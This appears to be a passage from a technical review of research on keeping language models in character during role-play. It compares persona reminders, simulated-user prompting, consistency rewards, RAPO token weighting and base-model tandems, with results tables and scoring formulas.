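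Much of what makes a villain convincing poses little danger outside the story. He can lie to the other characters, threaten them and enjoy it without giving the reader usable instructions for causing harm. A safeguard aimed at such instructions would weaken the portrayal less than one that makes the whole character more like the assistant. The difference matters most in simulations used to train students, where a patient who lies about his drinking has to lie well enough for a student to miss it.

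## What changes in prompting and training do to the scores

Reminding Tom that he is curt will probably shorten his next reply, whatever had made him talkative. So a remedy's success doesn't confirm the explanation behind it. A remedy can test an explanation only where that explanation predicts something the others don't, such as which reminder will work best.

### Reminding a model of its persona

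*Prompting Against Persona Drift* tested when to remind a model of its persona and what the reminder should contain. Four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, played a student with moderate or strong ADHD symptoms telling a friend about the school day. Each of the 1,200 conversations had 28 messages, half of them from the student. After every four messages, four model judges rated each of 18 symptoms from 0 to 3 based only on those messages, for a total between 0 and 54.

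One kind of reminder repeated the whole persona description. Another was two fixed sentences telling the model to remember the persona in its system prompt. The most specific kind was two to four sentences of advice, written by a separate model after it compared the latest ratings with those from the first check. For Tom, the advice might be "You have explained yourself at length twice. Answer the next question in a few words." The program removed each reminder after one reply.

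On the fixed schedule, reminders came after the second, fourth and sixth checks. On the adaptive schedule, they came whenever the total had moved about 4.3 points from its value at the first check.

| Reminder | Timing | First check | Last check | Reduction in rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Two fixed sentences | Fixed | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Two fixed sentences | Adaptive | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
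| Whole description | Fixed | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Whole description | Adaptive | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Specific advice | Adaptive | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

The percentages cover only the period after the second check, when reminders could begin to work. The student without reminders had already lost about 8 of its 20 points by that check, according to the study's fitted rates.

Adaptive timing had no consistent advantage over the fixed schedule, although it usually produced more than the fixed schedule's three reminders. A monitor can trigger a reminder only after the character has slipped. On the fixed schedule, each reminder had a brief effect. Scores hardly changed from one check to the next when there was a reminder between them, and fell by about 5 points when there wasn't, though that figure includes the steep early fall.

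### Whether the reminders support the attention explanation

Repeating the character's description helped slightly more than adding two sentences that contained none of it. This is consistent with the idea that a character fades because its description loses its share of the model's attention. The early fall in scores also fits, since that share shrinks fastest while the conversation is short.

Dilution explains the results for the specific advice less well. The advice was much shorter than the description and worked far better, which a loss of attention to the description does not predict. The model may have retained the fact that the student is restless but failed to work out how restlessness should show in an answer about homework. However, the comparison isn't clean, because the advice also drew on the ratings and the recent conversation. The researchers also did not measure attention,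 so the results are compatible with dilution but give it little specific support.

The scores may also fall early simply because a student who is asked about the school day mentions most of the symptoms in the first two replies and then moves on. The scoring would count this as drift, and the advice would push the student to keep bringing up the symptoms.

The 87% figure warrants particular caution because the advising model based its corrections on the same 18 items used to score the result. The same four models played the student and judged the conversations, with no human ratings. A student who fidgets on cue in every reply would score well, even if it sounded unnatural. Developers could reasonably start by repeating the full description every few exchanges, because this needs no monitor.

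### Asking for less agreeable users

With the rewritten prompt described earlier, some of GPT-5 mini's habits became more human, but its overall similarity to real customers fell. This suggests that excess politeness is not just a default, and that telling a simulated customer to be impatient can also change the rest of the performance.

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested how useful such prompts are for training assistants. They trained copies of a small assistant through conversations with different simulated users, then compared the copies on requests from real people. Three kinds of simulated user came from prompting a model to role-play, and a fourth came from fine-tuning that model on real users' messages, as with UserLM. The table shows how often a panel of model judges preferred each trained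 assistant to the untrained one (margins of about 2.7 points).

| Simulated user in training | Win rate over the untrained assistant |
|---|---|
| Role-played from the first message | 55.4% |
| Role-played after a real opening message | 59.9% |
| Role-played with instructions such as "Be Impatient" | 61.3% |
| Fine-tuned on real users' messages | 68.4% |

Giving simulated users instructions about manner helped compared with the plainest role-play. But the assistant trained with those users won only 51.0% of comparisons with the one whose simulated users began with a real message, which is within the margin of error. In a study with 283 people, an assistant trained with a role-played user did no better than the untrained one (50.6%), while the one trained with the fine-tuned user won 58.1% of the time.

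These results suggest that a simulator learns things from real messages that it can't get from a prompt about impatience. Suh and colleagues measured the assistants produced by the training, so the results don't show which simulated user sounds most human.

Politeness also can't account for all the errors in tests with simulated customers. If it only made an agent's job easier, the agent would always do worse with real people. In *Lost in Simulation*, an agent completed 39.0% of moderately hard tasks with American participants and 60% with a simulated customer. But on the hardest tasks, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people and never with the simulated customer. The researchers chose those tasks because five simulated attempts had all failed, so chance may explain part of the second gap. Each difficulty level also had only three tasks.

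### Rewarding consistency

A model playing a depressed patient may stop acting depressed after one or two sympathetic remarks. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, link this to preference training, which pushes models toward helpful and overly cheerful characters. If that is the cause, rewarding a model for staying in character should reverse the effect.

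They define three scores. In each, *J* is 1 if a model judge finds two texts consistent and 0 if it doesn't.

**Prompt-to-line consistency** is the share of the character's lines that fit the persona description *P*:

$$C_{\text{prompt}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} J(P, r_t)$$

**Line-to-line consistency** is the share of lines, after the first, that conflict with none of the character's earlier lines:

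$$C_{\text{line}} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T}\min_{i<t} J(r_i, r_t)$$

**Q&A consistency** uses *K* multiple-choice questions about the persona. The model answers them at every turn, and the judge compares each answer with the one from the description:

$$C_{\text{Q\&A}} = \frac{1}{TK}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{k=1}^{K} J(a_k, \hat a_{t,k})$$

The model sees its description again when it answers these questions, so it can answer correctly even if it has drifted from the persona in conversation. Line-to-line consistency can also miss drift. For two of three models, it rose in longer conversations while prompt-to-line consistency fell, probably because lines that no longer fit the persona still agree with one another.

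Abdulhai and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to play a chat partner with a life story, a student with a preferred way of learning, and a patient in therapy. They first fine-tuned it on simulated conversations, then used reinforcement learning to reward each line for prompt-to-line consistency, or agreement with the persona described in the prompt.

| Role | Original model | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
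|---|---|---|---|
| Chat partner | 0.619 | 0.980 | 0.981 |
| Student | 0.824 | 0.826 | 0.994 |
| Patient | 0.657 | 0.561 | 0.904 |

The paper reports that inconsistency fell by over 55%. If inconsistency is one minus the score, it fell by 95% for the chat partner, 97% for the student and 72% for the patient. Fine-tuning alone accounts for nearly all of the chat partner's improvement, so the evidence that reinforcement learning helps comes mainly from the other two roles.

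The original model's scores fit the preference-training explanation better than dilution. Its score as a patient fell from 0.74 in 10-line conversations to 0.57 in 60-line ones, but its score as a chat partner rose from 0.49 to 0.71. Length alone should have lowered the scores in both roles. A much larger Llama model scored 0.97 as a chat partner but only 0.64 as a patient, so the patient role seems hard for reasons other than model size. After reinforcement learning, the smaller model's score as a patient still fell in longer conversations, but only from 0.95 to 0.88. This improvement is weaker evidence about the cause, because a reward can strengthen a behaviour regardless of what had suppressed it.

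Thirty people checked the judge. On prompt-to-line consistency, they agreed with about 75% of its verdicts for the chat partner, 90% for the student and 88% for the patient. Some of the lines came from the trained models. The paper reports that people's ratings confirmed the improvement, but it gives no separate scores for those lines.

The judge was told to answer YES if a line contradicted the persona. In a sample conversation, it answered YES for three of a student's five lines after writing that each one matched the student's way of learning. The conversation scored 0.4, so part of the student's original inconsistency may have been the judge's error.

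Training left the model's general instruction-following almost unchanged, with a win rate of 22.5% on a standard test, compared with 22.9% before. Another model judge rated the trained patient at 40% for adaptivity and the chat partner at 72%, but without ratings from before training, we can't tell whether the patient had become less adaptable. The researchers acknowledge that their scores may penalise justified change. For example, a patient who improves in therapy could score lower for consistency than one who never does.

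### Giving more credit to words that depend on the character

Reinforcement learning can also make generic replies more common. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) observed in *Improving General Role-Playing Agents via Psychology-Grounded Reasoning and Role-Aware Policy Optimization* that models kept using stock gestures and phrases as their rewards rose, because the model judge gave them high scores. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives every token in a successful reply the same credit, so a stock phrase is reinforced as much as a detail only that character would mention.

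Their method, role-aware policy optimization (RAPO), gives extra credit to tokens that the persona description influenced. At each token, the training program compares the model's uncertainty about what comes next, measured as entropy *H*, without and with the description:

$$s_t = H_{\text{without}} - H_{\text{with}}$$

Differences smaller than 0.1 have no effect. Larger ones change the token's weight in training:

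$$w_t = \begin{cases} 1 + \min(|s_t|,\, 0.2) & \text{if the reply scored above average} \\ 1 - \min(|s_t|,\, 0.1) & \text{if it scored below average} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the entropy just before Tom says "broth" is 2.00 without his description and 1.85 with it. The difference of 0.15 gives the word a weight of 1.15 in a good reply and 0.90 in a bad one. Training on a bad reply therefore discourages character-specific words less than other words.

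The researchers also had the model reason about the situation and the character's feelings and goals before replying. The table shows scores on CoSER, a role-play benchmark that uses a model as the judge. Both trained versions include the reasoning step.

| Model | Score | Untrained | Ordinary reinforcement learning | RAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | Character fidelity | 35.7 | 34.6 | 39.3 |
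| | Average of four scores | 42.1 | 45.4 | 47.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Character fidelity | 37.4 | 34.5 | 37.5 |
| | Average of four scores | 41.3 | 45.8 | 47.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Character fidelity | 30.2 | 35.1 | 34.0 |
| | Average of four scores | 31.7 | 43.3 | 44.6 |

In both Qwen models, ordinary reinforcement learning raised the average score but lowered fidelity, as one would expect if the judge rewarded generic phrases. RAPO avoided that loss, but it left Qwen2.5's fidelity almost unchanged. Nearly all of Qwen2.5's improvement came from human-likeness and the two story scores. In Llama, RAPO did slightly worse on fidelity than ordinary reinforcement learning.

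Five doctoral students then compared scenes from the versions, using 20 samples for each of the three models. They preferred RAPO to the untrained model 70% of the time, and to versions trained with other kinds of reinforcement learning 55% to 60% of the time. The second comparison is the better test of the weighting, because those versions shared RAPO's reasoning step and reward. The students considered conversational ability, character consistency, interaction and moving the story along, which were also the reward's criteria for replies. They combined these into one overall verdict, so their preference doesn't show that the characters were more faithful.

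### How a reward can produce recitation or caricature

Prompt-to-line consistency has the same weakness as the earlier scores that favoured reply D, Tom's recital. The judge sees each line without the conversation around it, so Tom would score 1 if he answered every question with "I never learned to read".

One of the sample conversations from Abdulhai and colleagues scored a perfect 1.0 even though the character keeps reciting her persona. Anaís, a social work student who loves cooking, begins a line with "As a first-generation college student, I'm driven by the power of food", and her other lines are much the same. The conversation comes from before the reinforcement learning, so it shows a weakness in the score rather than an effect of the training.

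RAPO carries more risk of caricature. "Arrr" depends on the description of a sailor at least as much as "broth" does, so the weighting would strengthen either word in a reply that the judge scored highly. Only the judge's scores can prevent caricature, and the original problem was that the judge gave stock phrases high scores.

Neither paper measured recitation or exaggeration. The people who checked the consistency scores rated whether lines fitted the persona, and a line that just recites the persona's description does fit. The doctoral students saw longer scenes and may have marked down caricatures, but they gave only a single overall verdict, so we can't tell whether they did. A simple test would count how often a character mentions each detail of its description before and after training, then compare both counts with how often people mention such details about themselves.

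### Starting from a base model

If post-training makes replies more alike, base models should produce more varied and humanlike ones. Kang and colleagues tested this by comparing seven base models with their instruction-tuned or reasoning versions. Each model read part of a real conversation from one of five collections, including Reddit threads and travel bookings, and wrote eight versions of the person's next message.

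The researchers compared the messages with human ones using MAUVE, a score that reaches 1 when two collections of text are indistinguishable. The larger base models scored 0.95 to 0.97 on three collections, and their tuned versions scored substantially lower. On Reddit, the eight versions written by the base models also differed more from one another in wording and meaning than those written by the tuned models.

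In a travel-planning task where the simulated traveller has a list of private preferences, messages from tuned models contained 2.8 to 6.6 preferences on average, compared with 0.9 to 1.2 for base models and 0.9 for people. When the assistant opens by asking how the traveller is, the real person and the base model both answer that they are fine, while the tuned model answers that it is in town for the day and wants places with outdoor seating that are safe during the pandemic. Annotators noticed the same habit of giving too much information at once in simulated customers.

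Base models are harder to control. They sometimes wander off the subject, lose track of what the speaker wanted, or write something harmful. Kang and colleagues therefore propose a tandem, in which the base model writes several candidates and a tuned model picks one without changing it:

$$\hat u = \arg\max_{u \in \{u_1,\dots,u_N\}} s(u, c)$$

Here *c* is the conversation so far and *s* is the tuned model's rating. Verbalized Sampling also chooses among candidates, but its candidates come from a narrower range because the tuned model writes them.

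The tandem kept nearly all of the base model's variety and came closest to people in how it ordered conversational moves, such as requesting something and then supplying a detail. For sequences of three moves, its distance from human conversations was 0.28, where 0 means identical. The larger base models scored about 0.33 and their tuned versions 0.32 to 0.39. One tuned Qwen model was slightly closer to people than its base version, so base models don't always do better.

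The comparison probably favours base models, because they continued real conversations while the tuned models had only a brief instruction to continue as the user. Neither kind of model had to play a character from a description. To play Tom, a base model would need sample dialogue, and MAUVE would measure only whether his messages looked human as a group. Using a base model also wouldn't keep modern medicine out of his answers, since Kang and colleagues note that both kinds of model struggle to leave out what a character shouldn't know.

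The tandem's supervisor can filter out harmful messages, but a strict filter may also remove hostile messages that make a simulation realistic. Activation capping involves a similar tradeoff because it reduces harm by keeping the model closer to its assistant persona.

### What a persona costs on ordinary tasks

A persona can also interfere with a model's other instructions. *Persistent Personas?* found a trade-off between fidelity and following instructions. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, November 2026) measured this interference in a larger comparison, using real users' requests that assigned the model a role, such as cardiologist, and a version of each request without the role. Both versions had the same explicit rules, such as avoiding commas or ending with a fixed phrase. A program checked the rules and a model judge scored the content.

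The table shows the change, in percentage points of each scale, when the request included a persona.

| Model | Following explicit rules | Expert depth | Avoiding unsupported specifics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | −24.5 | +19.8 | −2.5 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | −27.0 | +18.5 | −1.6 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | −27.1 | +19.6 | +0.1 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | −28.9 | +19.3 | −0.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | −20.1 | +7.7 | +0.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −17.0 | −0.2 | −1.0 |
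| Gemini 3 Flash | −29.3 | +10.5 | −1.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −30.1 | +1.0 | −0.8 |

Every model broke more rules when it had a persona. The odds of following every rule were about an eighth of the odds without one, and adjusting for reply length made almost no difference. Compliance fell most for rules about the content of the reply and less for rules about its form. This fits the idea that instructions compete, since a persona also shapes what a reply contains.

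Replies with a persona contained slightly more unsupported specifics, such as statistics and named institutions, because they were longer and had more room for invented details. Once Ji and colleagues adjusted for length, the difference was no longer significant.

The gain in expert depth is credible for most of the models. On 100 pairs of replies, three people agreed with the judge about as well as they agreed with one another. But a more expert answer isn't necessarily better role-play. A model told to be a cardiologist may give better medical advice without sounding like any particular doctor.

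Most of the roles were professional, so the figures may not apply to fictional characters. Tom's curt replies might contain fewer invented details because they are shorter. Curtness wouldn't necessarily help him follow a rule about commas, so a game studio that needs his lines in a fixed format should test that separately.

### The interventions compared

| Intervention | Cause it bears on | Score improved | Score harmed |
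|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating the description | Description loses influence | Symptom score declined 35–38% more slowly | None shown; naturalness not measured |
| Specific advice | Model fails to apply the description | Symptom score declined 87% more slowly | None shown; naturalness not measured |
| Prompting simulated users to act more like real ones | Politeness is only a default | Usefulness for training, compared with plain role-play | Overall similarity to real customers, with the rewritten GPT-5 mini prompt |
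| Rewarding consistency | Preference training favours cheerful helpfulness | Prompt-to-line consistency in all three roles | None shown; recitation not measured |
| RAPO | Judges reward generic phrases | Average role-play score in all three models | Fidelity in Llama, compared with ordinary reinforcement learning |
| Base model or tandem | Post-training narrows replies | Variety and closeness to human text | Control, mainly with a base model alone |
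| Adding a persona to a task | Instructions compete | Expert depth in most models | Following explicit rules, by 17 to 30 points |
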